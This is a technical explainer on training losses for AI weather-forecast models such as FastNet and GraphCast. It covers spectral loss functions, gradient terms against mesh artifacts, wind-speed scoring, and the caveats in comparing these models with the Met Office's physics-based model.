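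Take a scale with a coherence of 0.6, and again use units that give the truth a variance of 1. For a forecast with spread $s$, the new loss is

$$(s-1)^2 + 2\max(s^2, 1)(1 - 0.6).$$

| Forecast spread $s$ | Amplitude term | Coherence term in MSE | MSE | Coherence term in new loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | **0.64** | 0.80 | 0.96 |
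| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Blurring the forecast from $s = 1$ to $s = 0.6$ adds 0.16 to the amplitude term. Under MSE, it also takes 0.32 off the coherence term, so the total loss falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and the blurred forecast scores better. Under the new loss, the coherence term stays at 0.80, so blurring raises the total from 0.80 to 0.96 and the sharp forecast scores better.

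Placing features more accurately still lowers the new loss, and for faint features it lowers the new loss more than it lowers MSE. If the coherence of the blurred forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the MSE falls by 0.12 and the new loss by 0.20. Subich et al. suggest that using the new loss from the start of training might help a model learn to predict fine detail. They didn't test this because of the amount of computing required, and they note that the blurring caused by MSE might instead speed up early training.

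The calculation has to treat each scale separately because, if it compared only the total variation, a model could make up for missing fine detail by exaggerating larger features. The formula has no settings to tune and is zero only for a perfect forecast, so it can directly replace MSE in training. It can also be used to score models. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for AI models of exoplanet climates, used the square root of the loss to check whether RMSE favours models with smoother output, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

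### Stronger features can still be in the wrong place

The new loss still favours blending the possible outcomes over choosing one. In the earlier example, a storm is equally likely to cross either of two areas, raising the wind there by 10 m/s. The best forecast under MSE is 5 m/s in both areas. If the scale is fine enough for the two possible storms to be uncorrelated, a forecast of 10 m/s in one area has an expected new loss of 1.00 in units of the storm's power, because the loss is 0 if the storm goes there and 2 if it does not. Forecasting 5 m/s in both areas gives 0.67, and about 7 m/s in both gives 0.59.

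So the best forecast under the new loss contains two fairly strong storms, even though only one can occur. A forecast can therefore have the right amount of detail without committing to one outcome, although the Met Office contrasts blurring with "committing to a precise, physically consistent structure".

A GraphCast example fits this explanation. Subich et al. compared forecasts of Storm Eunice, which hit north-western Europe in February 2022, from the original GraphCast and a version retrained with the new loss. They filtered the maps to bring out features smaller than about 800 km. Both versions produced very similar patterns, but the retrained model's were stronger. In this case, retraining seems mainly to have strengthened detail that the model was already predicting.

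The amplitude term also doesn't measure where on the globe the detail is. Spherical harmonics are wave patterns that cover the whole sphere, and $P_k$ adds up the power of all $2k+1$ patterns with wavenumber $k$, which is 201 patterns at wavenumber 100. Too much detail over the Pacific can therefore offset too little over Europe, and only the coherence term penalises the mismatch.

Chappell and colleagues tried to fix this in the newer FastNet with a location-sensitive loss. It applies the same amplitude and coherence formula to wavelets, which are short wave patterns confined to a small area. The team also tested a version based on ordinary, domain-wide waves. The wavelet version produced more realistic power spectra and largely avoided the other version's loss of point-by-point accuracy. It also generally beat MSE, most clearly for wind, on a score that tolerates small position errors by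 comparing each weather station with a neighbourhood of grid points.

### The Canadian test on GraphCast

Subich et al. began with a public version of GraphCast that Google DeepMind had trained with MSE on rollouts of up to twelve steps. They continued training it with the new loss on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, first on 25,000 batches of eight examples with single six-hour steps, then on 7,500 batches with rollouts that lengthened in stages to twelve steps. They tested the resulting model on data from 2022.

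The retraining took about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. The team expected a short retraining to be enough because GraphCast's amplitudes had quickly adjusted to match its coherence during MSE training.

The headline improvement from 1,250 km to 160 km refers to GraphCast's effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model behaves realistically, which is usually much coarser than the grid spacing. But Subich et al. defined the two figures differently:

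| Model | Effective resolution | How they defined it |
|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 1,250 km (wavenumber 32) | Scale at which five-day forecasts have lost 25% of the true power |
| Retrained GraphCast | 160 km (wavenumber 250) | Scale below which long forecasts have more power than the truth |

They changed the definition because the retrained model lost only a little power at intermediate scales and regained it at finer ones. A small change in the 25% cut-off would therefore have greatly changed its effective resolution. The change is defensible, but the eightfold improvement compares two figures calculated under different definitions. Both definitions measure only the amount of detail, so neither shows whether a 160 km feature is in the right place.

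In a later Canadian study, *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller improvement. They tested the loss on GEML, the Canadian weather service's model, which is built from GraphCast's code. By a strict measure for moving weather systems, GEML's resolution only doubled, from wavenumber 16 (about 2,500 km) to wavenumber 32 (about 1,250 km).

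Subich et al. suggest that the slight smoothing left in the retrained GraphCast comes from training on rollouts, because each intermediate forecast must also be a good starting point for the next step. The new loss may also contribute. At a coherence of 0.6, a forecast whose spread is 10% too small has a loss of 0.81, while one whose spread is 10% too large has a loss of 0.98. A model that cannot match the power exactly therefore gets a lower loss with slightly too little power than with slightly too much.

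Long forecasts have the opposite problem at the finest scales, where they contain more energy than the real atmosphere. The excess was worse in a version retrained only on single steps, where it began at about 450 km and long forecasts were less coherent with the truth at every scale. Training on rollouts therefore helped limit the excess, but the rollouts covered only the first three days, so training did not directly correct anything that built up later.

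### Is the added detail useful?

A model could match the power of real weather by adding noise largely unrelated to the surrounding weather. To check for this, Subich et al. built lagged ensembles from GraphCast's single forecasts. Each ensemble consisted of nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart and used as a set of possible outcomes. Useful detail should make the forecasts differ in realistic ways without making their average less accurate.

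The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes the average absolute error of the forecasts and gives credit for differences between them. Lower is better. These are the scores at a lead time of five days:

| Quantity | Original | Retrained with MSE | Retrained with mean absolute error | Retrained with new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 84.3 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
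| Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | 0.691 | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | 0.523 | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.510 |
| East–west wind, 850 hPa (m/s) | 1.340 | 1.335 | 1.313 | 1.341 |

The new loss improved most scores on the original model, and the error of the ensemble average changed little. This is evidence that the added detail is more than noise. But over half of the improvement for geopotential, and about 70% for temperature, also appeared when the team continued training with MSE.

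Mean absolute error did better still, even though its forecasts were blurrier. It beat the new loss in eight of the twelve comparisons that Subich et al. list for these four quantities at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days. This may be partly because CRPS includes an absolute error term. These scores do not show that the new loss is the best choice for an ensemble.

Rain forecasts improved only slightly at long lead times and got worse at short ones. Subich et al. explain that rain is patchy and never negative, so a sum of global waves describes it poorly.

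The benefit is clearer for strong winds. In forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, and the error grew with lead time. After retraining, the cyclones were about as intense as in ECMWF's analyses, which themselves somewhat underestimate the intensity of the observed storms.

The errors in the cyclones' positions did not change. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and the original model already predicted those winds well. In a five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian, both versions put the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

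At weather stations across North America, the retrained model's five-day forecasts also had a more realistic range of wind speeds, while the original's winds were too light throughout. The analyses used for retraining also underestimate strong winds. In one season, the strongest 2% of observed winds were above about 11.5 m/s, while the strongest 2% in the analyses were above only about 10 m/s. Retraining on those analyses therefore could not be expected to make the forecast winds as strong as those observed. Temperature extremes were equally realistic in both versions.

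### Does the loss work on other models?

GraphCast, GEML and FastNet use similar graph neural networks, so it is useful to test the loss on a different design. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) used a transformer that divides the weather map into small patches. They trained it with MSE and switched to the new loss for the last 5% of training. The RMSE hardly changed, but fine scales kept more power. In one-day forecasts, the power spectrum of humidity at 700 hPa closely matched ERA5's, while forecasts from the versions trained only with MSE were clearly blurred.

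Separovic and colleagues found that the version of Canada's GEML trained with the new loss was as coherent with the analyses as the MSE version at all scales until about day five, but less coherent at large scales after that. It also slightly exaggerated the atmosphere's permanent, seasonal features.

The Canadian service invented the new loss but chose the MSE version for its main medium-range system, which it planned to introduce in May 2026. It is exploring the new loss for a system that forecasts 84 hours ahead.

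### How FastNet uses the loss

FastNet uses a reduced Gaussian grid, but the software that Dunstan and colleagues use to calculate spherical harmonics requires an ordinary latitude–longitude grid. They therefore convert both the forecast and the ERA5 data to a 1° latitude–longitude grid at every training step. They calculate the conversion weights in advance and store them in a matrix that is mostly zeros, so each conversion takes one fast matrix multiplication.

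The software then splits every variable at every level into waves and calculates the loss at each wavenumber. The total, averaged over forecast steps and training examples, is

$$L = \sum_j s_j\,w_j\,\beta_j \sum_k \gamma_k\,\text{AMSE}_{j,k},$$

where $\text{AMSE}_{j,k}$ is the new loss for variable $j$ at wavenumber $k$. The factors $s_j$ and $w_j$ are the same as in FastNet's standard loss. The team added $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_k$.

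The factor $\beta_j$ balances the variables. The power of geopotential falls more than a million-fold between the largest and smallest scales, but that of humidity falls only about a thousand-fold. Without a correction, the loss gave too much weight to humidity and north–south wind and too little to temperature and geopotential. To set $\beta_j$, the team calculated the loss between consecutive six-hourly ERA5 states, averaged it over a year, and took the inverse.

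When states are that close together, the new loss is nearly the same as MSE, so $\beta_j$ makes almost the same adjustment as $s_j$. Since $s_j$ already accounts for how much each variable changes in six hours, applying both gives extra weight to variables that change slowly. This fits the team's aim, because geopotential and temperature usually change more slowly, relative to their overall variation, than humidity and north–south wind.

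The factor $\gamma_k$ gives small scales more weight. Without it, errors at wavenumbers above about 50 hardly affect the loss, because those scales have so little power. The team made $\gamma_k$ grow in proportion to $k^{\sqrt{3}}$, with a minimum of 1 so that no scale would lose weight. Between wavenumbers 10 and 100, $\gamma_k$ grows by a factor of 54 at most. If power falls with the cube of the wavenumber, power drops by a factor of 1,000 over the same range, so errors at large scales still affect the loss most.

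These additions make FastNet's loss more complex than the Canadian original, and Dunstan and colleagues do not report how much $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_k$ each contribute to the results.

The team applied the new loss only after fine-tuning FastNet with MSE:

| Rollout length (steps) | Training updates | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,525 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 7,305 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 7,305 | 0.0000001 |
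| 8 | 7,305 | 0.0000001 |
| 12 | 7,305 | 0.0000001 |

With eight examples per update, the single-step stage makes about five passes through the training data, and each later stage makes about one. The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model's internal numbers, is also 100 times higher in the single-step stage, so most of the change to the model probably happened there. The team chose this schedule by trial and error, looking for one that reduced the blur without raising the RMSE much.

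### What changed in FastNet's forecasts

On forecasts for 2022, the retrained model's RMSE was only a few percent above baseline FastNet's. Dunstan and colleagues did not report a control in which the baseline received the same amount of extra training with MSE. Such a control might have had a lower RMSE than the baseline, which would mean the new loss raised RMSE by somewhat more than this comparison shows. The control's forecasts are much less likely to have been sharper than the baseline's, since more MSE training did not fix GraphCast's blurring.

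Retraining changed the power spectra far more. Both models matched ERA5 at large scales, but the retrained model kept much more power than the baseline between wavenumbers 10 and 100, and its spectrum changed less as the lead time grew from 6 to 72 hours. The retrained model also forecast stronger winds for Hurricane Ian.

To sum up each spectrum in one number, the team used the logarithmic spectral error (LSE):

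$$\text{LSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left[\log_{10}P_k(f) - \log_{10}P_k(t)\right]^2},$$

where $K$ is the highest wavenumber in the sum. A forecast with half the true power at some scale is off by 0.3 there, and one with a tenth is off by 1. Logarithms make the error depend on the ratio of the two powers, so fine scales count as much as large ones despite their tiny share of the total. The LSE was clearly lower for the retrained model.

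### When a better spectral error is misleading

For temperature at 850 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa, the LSE improved as the lead time increased. Forecasts do not become more realistic at longer lead times, so this improvement must have another cause.

Dunstan and colleagues traced it to spurious power near wavenumber 100, which appears in both models and grows with lead time. Blurring removes real power at these scales, while the spurious power adds to the total. Suppose blurring leaves 40% of the true power at one wavenumber, which gives a logarithmic error of 0.40. If spurious patterns then add 50% of the true power, the total rises to 90% and the error falls to 0.05. The spectrum now looks almost perfect there, although more than half of the forecast's power at that wavenumber is artificial.

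The LSE cannot detect this because it compares only amounts of power, not coherence. The team therefore recalculated it using only wavenumbers up to 50, where the spurious power has little effect. The baseline's error then grew steadily with lead time, as expected from blurring, and the retrained model still had a much lower error. The truncated score is therefore more reliable evidence that the new loss reduces blur.

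Retraining with the new loss did not reduce the spurious power, which has a wavelength close to the scale of FastNet's internal mesh. The team had to change the loss in a different way to suppress it.

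## How were the mesh patterns and weak winds corrected?

The gradient terms removed most of the spurious power near wavenumber 100, and scoring wind speed separately from direction strengthened the forecast winds. Both changes affect only training, so the trained network has the same structure as before and takes no longer to run.

### A honeycomb in Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán struck north-western Europe on 1 and 2 November 2023. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the storm's central pressure fell by 34 hPa in 24 hours and that at least 16 people died. Dunstan and colleagues examined FastNet's forecasts for 00:00 on 2 November, made 24, 72 and 120 hours ahead. In the baseline's forecasts, the lines of equal pressure were unrealistically sharp and noisy. Maps of the geostrophic wind showed a clear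 honeycomb pattern at all three lead times, and the pattern was more visible at longer ones.

The geostrophic wind is an idealised wind calculated from the pressure field. Air starts to move towards low pressure, but the Earth's rotation deflects it, to the right in the northern hemisphere. When the two effects balance, the air flows along the lines of equal pressure, and it flows faster where the lines are closer together. In terms of the geopotential $\Phi$, which is roughly the height of a pressure level multiplied by gravity, the eastward and northward parts are

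$$u_g = -\frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y}, \qquad v_g = \frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ points east, $y$ points north, and $f$, which measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, is about 0.00011 per second at 50° north.

Because the formula uses slopes, it exaggerates small ripples, especially short ones. Suppose a forecast adds a false 2 m ripple to the height of the 850 hPa level. Nobody would notice it on a height map of a deep storm, where the level dips by hundreds of metres. A ripple 4,000 km long would change the geostrophic wind at 50° north by less than 0.3 m/s, but one 400 km long would change it by about 2.8 m/s because its slopes are ten times steeper.

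The honeycomb maps show winds calculated from FastNet's pressure field, which is too rough to calculate slopes from. This matters to anyone who derives other quantities from the field, but FastNet also forecasts the wind directly, and a user of the model would read that forecast instead. Charlton-Perez and colleagues found similar small-scale roughness in four other AI models, and the calculated winds looked plausible after smoothing. But smoothing a finished forecast also removes real detail of the same size, and by then the model has already used its own ripples as input to later steps.

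### Tracing the pattern to the mesh

The cells of the honeycomb line up with the nodes of FastNet's internal mesh, and Dunstan and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the cause. The power spectrum fits the mesh less closely, with excess power at a wavelength not quite twice the distance between nodes. This is close to the shortest wave the mesh can represent, which has one node on the crest and the next in the trough.

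An earlier experiment is better evidence because it removed the mesh. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) describes a 1° model with the same kind of icosahedral mesh. Hexagonal patterns began to form in its forecasts after about six days, but they did not appear in a simpler, slightly less accurate version that worked directly on the latitude–longitude grid. *Graph-based Neural Weather Prediction for Limited Area Modeling* (2023) reports circular patterns in a regional model, centred on the mesh nodes with the most connections, which again links the shape of the error to the layout of the mesh.

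FastNet's decoder probably contributes to the mesh patterns. It calculates the forecast at each grid point from the three mesh nodes at the corners of the surrounding triangle, so a neighbouring grid point across the triangle's edge uses a different set of three. Unless the network learns to make the two calculations agree, the forecast changes abruptly at the edge. Daub and colleagues warned that the links between grid and mesh might cause local patterns like these that would barely affect global RMSE scores, but they did not investigate them.

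The mesh explains the shape of the pattern, and the loss function helps to explain why training does not remove it. MSE scores each point separately, so it penalises a small ripple only slightly and does not measure how neighbouring points relate. The same problem affects Google's WeatherNext models, whose probabilistic loss also scores points one at a time. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports honeycombs mainly in quantities with little weight in the loss, such as humidity high in the atmosphere. The honeycombs barely showed in the power spectra, so checking the spectra alone can miss them.

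*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that the successor model scores better than ECMWF's AI ensemble on most measures, but hexagons remain visible in its individual forecasts, most severely in rain and in the forecasts for weather stations. They are fainter in the ensemble median. According to the paper, scoring points separately lets the model improve its score at each point while getting the relations between points wrong.

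### Scoring slopes as well as values

Suppose one temperature forecast is 1°C too warm at four neighbouring points, and another is 1°C too warm at the first two and 1°C too cold at the last two. Both have an MSE of 1. The first has the right slope throughout, but the second has a false step of 2°C in the middle, so gradient terms make it score worse.

For each field $x$, the team calculated its slope in the east–west and north–south directions and added the squared errors of both slopes to the loss. Before weighting, the loss for one field at one grid point becomes

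$$(\hat{x}-x)^2 + (D_x\hat{x}-D_x x)^2 + (D_y\hat{x}-D_y x)^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the forecast and $D_x$ and $D_y$ are matrices that turn a field into its slopes. The team rescaled every slope field to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that slopes and values count about equally. Each slope then gets its weight from the same scheme as the ordinary fields. FastNet does not forecast the slopes. The computer derives them from the forecast and from ERA5 during training, then compares the two.

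Calculating an east–west slope is simple, because FastNet's grid points lie along circles of latitude. The matrix combines the values at two points on either side:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial \lambda} \approx \frac{x_{i-2} - 8x_{i-1} + 8x_{i+1} - x_{i+2}}{12h},$$

where $\lambda$ is distance to the east and $h$ is the spacing between points. A 400 km ripple covers about four grid points, and at that length the formula recovers about 85% of the true slope, enough for the loss to register the honeycomb.

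North–south slopes are harder to calculate because the points on neighbouring circles of latitude do not line up. For each point, the team found the nearest neighbours on the adjacent circles, measured how far north or south they lay, and calculated a separate set of weights. Near the poles, where points are missing on one side, they used the points on the other side. All these weights depend only on the grid, so the computer calculates them once and stores them in the matrices, and each training step needs only two extra matrix multiplications.

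Dunstan and colleagues report that the gradient terms had almost no effect on training speed and raised memory use by an average of 0.6% with MSE and 1.2% with the spherical harmonic loss. They could therefore include the terms from the start of pre-training.

Adding the terms only in fine-tuning worked badly. The RMSE rose quickly, but the honeycomb faded only after roughly 45 more passes through the data, or about 30% of the pre-training schedule. The spherical harmonic loss needed only about nine passes to reduce the blur. This may be because a trained network can sharpen its forecasts by strengthening patterns it already produces, but to remove the honeycomb it has to change how it converts information between the mesh and the grid.

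### A smoother storm in the wrong place

Including gradient terms from pre-training onwards removed the honeycomb from the Ciarán maps, even at 120 hours, and made the pressure contours much smoother. Across forecasts for 2022, the excess power near wavenumber 100 shrank considerably and effectively disappeared for most variables, including sea-level pressure. A little remained in geopotential, where even a faint ripple is noticeable because real geopotential has extremely little power at these scales.

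The RMSE was worse than the baseline's but better than the Global Model's. Dunstan and colleagues illustrate the larger error with Storm Ciarán, whose centre was much too far west in the long-range forecasts. The storm did not contribute to the scores, because it happened in November 2023 and the team calculated the RMSE for 2022. One misplaced storm also does not show that gradient terms generally push storms west.

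In principle, gradient terms need not make the RMSE worse. The average of the possible outcomes minimises the expected MSE of both the values and the slopes, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Gradient terms used with MSE therefore penalise the honeycomb, which is not part of any possible outcome, but leave the incentive to blur.

A network of limited size and training time has to prioritise some errors over others. Taking the slope of a wave multiplies its amplitude by the wavenumber, and the loss then squares the result. An error at wavenumber 100 therefore counts 100 times as much in the slope terms as an equal error at wavenumber 10. This makes training put more weight on fine-scale errors, so forecasts of the large-scale pattern that steers storms may get worse. If this explains the higher RMSE, a smaller weight on the slopes might remove the honeycomb with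 a smaller increase in RMSE.

### Why MSE favours weak winds

MSE adds up the squared errors in the eastward and northward parts of the wind. If the true speed is $V$, the forecast speed is $s$ and the direction is wrong by an angle $\theta$, the total is

$$(s-V)^2 + 2sV(1-\cos\theta).$$

This has the same form as the MSE at a single wavenumber, with direction in place of coherence. The penalty for a wrong direction grows with the forecast speed, so a model can reduce it by forecasting a weaker wind. The total is lowest when $s = V\cos\theta$.

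If the true wind is 20 m/s and the forecast direction is off by 30°, forecasting the correct speed gives a squared error of about 107. Forecasting $20\cos 30°$, or about 17.3 m/s, gives 100. The second forecast scores better even though it has the same direction error and the wrong speed.

| Direction error | Speed with the lowest squared error, for a true wind of 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 10° | 19.7 m/s |
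| 30° | 17.3 m/s |
| 45° | 14.1 m/s |
| 60° | 10.0 m/s |
| 90° | 0 m/s |

A model can't predict its direction error, but it can learn how uncertain the direction usually is. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow 30° to either side of due east, the average is an eastward wind of 17.3 m/s. The average is zero for a light wind that is equally likely to blow from the east or the west.

Weak forecast winds matter because damage rises steeply with wind speed. Charlton-Perez and colleagues note that researchers often assume losses grow with the cube of the gust speed, measured relative to a threshold.

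### Scoring speed and direction separately

The team left FastNet's inputs and outputs unchanged and altered only how the loss compares winds. From each pair of wind components $u$ and $v$, the computer calculates the speed and a direction arrow of length 1:

$$s = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \left(\frac{u}{s},\, \frac{v}{s}\right).$$

Wind direction is easier to train on as a vector than as a compass angle. Nearly identical winds from 359° and 1° have similar vectors, but their angles differ numerically by 358.

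FastNet forecasts wind at 14 levels, including 10 m, so the loss gains 14 speed fields. The arrow's two components keep the weights of the old wind components, and speed gets five times that weight. In the example above, the direction penalty for a 30° error is now the same at any forecast speed, so forecasting 17.3 m/s instead of 20 m/s adds a speed error without reducing the direction penalty.

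Dunstan and colleagues tested this change by itself on six-hour forecasts of the 10 m wind in 2022. The baseline had forecast too many near-calm winds, as expected from the averaging argument. The new version's distribution of wind speeds was closer to the true one, and it forecast more strong winds. Average speeds were still mostly too low, but by less than before.

The highest winds remained too weak in both versions. According to the team, this is because strong winds are rare, so reducing errors in ordinary winds lowers the training loss more. The new loss also still uses squared error for speed, which is minimised by forecasting the average of the possible speeds. If winds of 10 m/s and 30 m/s are equally likely, that forecast is 20 m/s. The change therefore removes the weakening caused by uncertain direction but not by uncertain speed.

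Direction improved in light winds and got worse in strong ones, which the team attributes to the extra weight on speed. Another explanation is that the old loss penalized a 30° error in a 40 m/s wind 64 times as much as the same error in a 5 m/s wind, while the new loss penalizes them equally, so direction in strong winds now counts for much less. Weighting the direction error by wind speed might correct this, but the team does not report trying it.

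After 72 hours, the relative errors in wind speed and direction were closer to zero than the baseline's at every level of the atmosphere. Dunstan and colleagues write that the improvement includes extreme winds, but they group their 72-hour results by height, not wind speed. They sorted direction errors by wind speed in the six-hour test, where the results for strong winds were worse. The abstract's claim that the new representation "reduces directional bias" therefore needs a qualification for strong winds.

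### What remains in FastNet v1.1

Forecasts of Ciarán from v1.1, which combines all three changes, still show no honeycomb, so restoring fine detail did not bring the mesh pattern back. Dunstan and colleagues report that six-hour forecasts of the 10 m wind clearly improve on the baseline in both speed and direction, particularly in strong winds. When they tested the wind change alone, direction became less accurate. They do not explain the reversal, and they did not train versions with only two of the three changes, which might have shown its cause.

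The team presents these gains in maps and graphs, without summary numbers. The team also says the combined model has much better spectra, but the preprint contains no power spectrum for v1.1. The direct evidence comes from versions trained with either the spherical harmonic loss or the gradient terms alone. Combining the two could change the result, because both give small scales more weight. Between wavenumbers 10 and 100, the spherical harmonic loss raises the weight by a factor of up to 54, and the gradient terms raise it by another factor of 100. Together these increases exceed the thousandfold drop in the atmosphere's power over that range, so fine scales could dominate the gradient part of the loss. The team acknowledges that gradient terms may upset its chosen weights.

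The Met Office's announcement lists "higher, more accurate peak wind speeds" among the results of its tests on Hurricane Ian and Storm Ciarán. For Ciarán, the preprint shows a smoother pressure field and a cleaner geostrophic wind, but it does not compare FastNet's own forecast of the peak wind with the peak wind in ERA5, or report whether v1.1 still puts the storm too far west.

Outside researchers can check both points by running the released model, but they cannot repeat the training from the release. The Met Office and Alan Turing Institute model card lists only weighted MSE and the spherical harmonic loss as training objectives, without mentioning the gradient terms or the wind change. The release also does not support further training.

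## Is FastNet as accurate as the Met Office's physics-based model?

Dunstan and colleagues report that in tests covering 2022, FastNet v1.1 had a lower RMSE, the standard accuracy score, than the Met Office's Global Model for most combinations of variable and lead time up to seven days. The exception was geopotential at 500 hPa, which the Global Model predicted better at shorter lead times. However, FastNet started from data that benefited from later observations, and forecasts that average over possible outcomes score better on RMSE.

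The researchers write that v1.1's RMSE performance "exceeds" the Global Model's. In its announcement, the Met Office more cautiously calls FastNet's accuracy "comparable" and better "for some metrics". "Comparable" is the safer word given how the team ran the test.

### Where the Global Model wins

The exception matters because meteorologists have long used 500 hPa geopotential as a main measure of forecast skill. The 500 hPa level is about 5.5 km up, with roughly half the mass of the atmosphere above it. It is lower where the air beneath it is cold and higher where that air is warm, so a map of its geopotential shows the large atmospheric waves whose winds steer storms.

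The newer versions of FastNet also overtook the Global Model in accuracy later in the forecast than version 1.0 did. Version 1.0 overtook it after four days, according to Daub and colleagues, but baseline FastNet and the version with the spherical harmonic loss did so only at six days.

Dunstan and colleagues speculate that the loss function gives geopotential too little weight, and that rebalancing the weights would correct the problem. This is plausible because temperature at 2 m has a weight of 1, while geopotential at 500 hPa has a weight of about 0.083 (500 divided by the sum of the 13 pressure levels). An error in 2 m temperature therefore adds 12 times as much to the loss as an equal error in 500 hPa geopotential, when both are measured relative to how much each quantity normally changes in six hours.

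But FastNet's weights follow those of GraphCast, which is more accurate, so the weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Raising the weight of geopotential would reduce the relative weight of the other variables, which might make their forecasts worse. The team has left this experiment for future work.

### Stronger opponents

Daub and colleagues compared FastNet v1.0 with the Global Model on six quantities: 500 hPa geopotential, 850 hPa temperature, the two components of the 10 m wind, 2 m temperature and sea-level pressure. FastNet's advantage was generally largest about 48 hours into the forecast. They link this to fine-tuning, which trained FastNet on rollouts of about that length.

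They also compared v1.0 with GraphCast and with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, IFS-HRES. FastNet did not match GraphCast, but they describe it as competitive with IFS-HRES. They say most other leading AI models score between IFS-HRES and GraphCast.

ECMWF's model is a harder benchmark than the Global Model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre increased its lead over other global centres in medium-range upper-air forecasts. Beating the Global Model therefore does not show that FastNet is more accurate than the best physics-based forecast.

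### Accuracy by region

RMSE measures the size of the errors. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether a forecast puts unusual conditions in the right places. It compares departures from the climatology, the normal value for that place, date and time of day. If the normal temperature is 15°C, a forecast of 19°C and an outcome of 18°C are departures of +4°C and +3°C. For one forecast map,

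$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)(t_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (t_i - c_i)^2}},$$

where $c_i$ is the climatology at grid point $i$ and $w_i$ is the area that the point represents. The final score is the average over all the forecasts. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly, and a forecast that simply follows the climatology gets 0. Below about 0.6, a forecast is generally no longer useful for locating large weather systems.

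Daub and colleagues calculated the ACC of 850 hPa temperature and sea-level pressure for the tropics (30°N to 30°S) and for the rest of each hemisphere. FastNet v1.0 generally scored higher than the Global Model, except for pressure south of 30°S, where the Global Model was better. Dunstan and colleagues chart the same score for v1.1, but their written summary covers only RMSE.

Blur affects ACC less directly than it affects RMSE. Halving every departure from climatology in a forecast leaves its ACC unchanged, but removing only the least predictable detail can raise it. Suppose large scales account for 90% of the variance and have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, while small scales account for 10% and have a correlation of 0.2. The full forecast has an overall correlation of 0.83. Deleting the small scales raises this to 0.85, although the forecast now contains less information. A higher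 ACC may therefore be partly due to smoothing.

### FastNet had later observations

In the 2022 test, FastNet started each forecast from ERA5, while the Global Model started from its own operational analysis. A forecasting centre has to finish an operational analysis in time for the forecast to be useful, so it can include only the observations that have arrived by then. ECMWF compiled ERA5 afterwards, without this deadline.

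ECMWF builds ERA5 in 12-hour blocks, from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and from 21:00 to 09:00, so its estimates for noon and midnight can draw on observations made up to nine hours later. Daub and colleagues used these two starting times to compare FastNet with the Global Model, so some of FastNet's starting states contained information about weather that it then had to forecast.

This helps most at short lead times, since nine hours is three-quarters of a 12-hour forecast but only about 5% of a seven-day one. FastNet was still less accurate than the Global Model at predicting 500 hPa geopotential at short lead times, and the gap might have been wider with equal starting data.

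The problem is common in this field. Brocker et al. (2026) note that earlier studies typically started AI models from ERA5. They describe a 2024 comparison by Ben Bouallègue and colleagues that instead started Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model, and an operational physics-based model from the same conditions. Daub and colleagues acknowledge that FastNet needs further testing from operational analyses before the Met Office can rely on it. The Met Office's live trial starts both FastNet and the Global Model from the Global Model's analysis.

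### What counts as the truth?

Every score also depends on the record used to judge the forecasts. Daub and colleagues judged FastNet against ERA5 and the Global Model against its own analysis, which favoured both models. An analysis relies partly on a short forecast from the same model, so the Global Model's analysis contains some of that model's recurring errors. FastNet was trained on ERA5, so it learned to reproduce ERA5's errors too.

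Dunstan and colleagues appear instead to have compared all the models with ERA5, judging by several captions in their preprint. If that includes the Global Model, the comparison gave FastNet an advantage. The Global Model would have an error even at the start of the forecast, because its analysis differs from ERA5, whereas FastNet would start with none.

This too matters most at short range. If the two kinds of error are independent, their squares add. An error of 1 unit from the difference between the analyses then raises the RMSE by 41% (from 1 to 1.41) when the forecast error is 1 unit, but by only 2% (from 5 to 5.10) when the forecast error has grown to 5 units.

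Judging the Global Model against ERA5 should have made FastNet overtake it sooner on 500 hPa geopotential, but FastNet overtook it after six days instead of four. The captions may be loosely worded, and the Global Model may still have been judged against its own analysis. Alternatively, the later FastNet models may have been less accurate for this variable, by enough to outweigh the change in scoring. The journal abstract doesn't show which explanation is right, because Dunstan and colleagues compare the combined model there only with an MSE-trained model.

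### What the scoring grid hides

Before scoring the forecasts, both teams converted them to a 1.5° grid, whose points are about 167 km apart from north to south. FastNet's grid spacing is about 104 km and the Global Model's is about 10 km. At the latitude of southern England, one cell of the scoring grid covers fewer than two FastNet cells but nearly 180 Global Model cells. For each model, the conversion averages these cells into one value.

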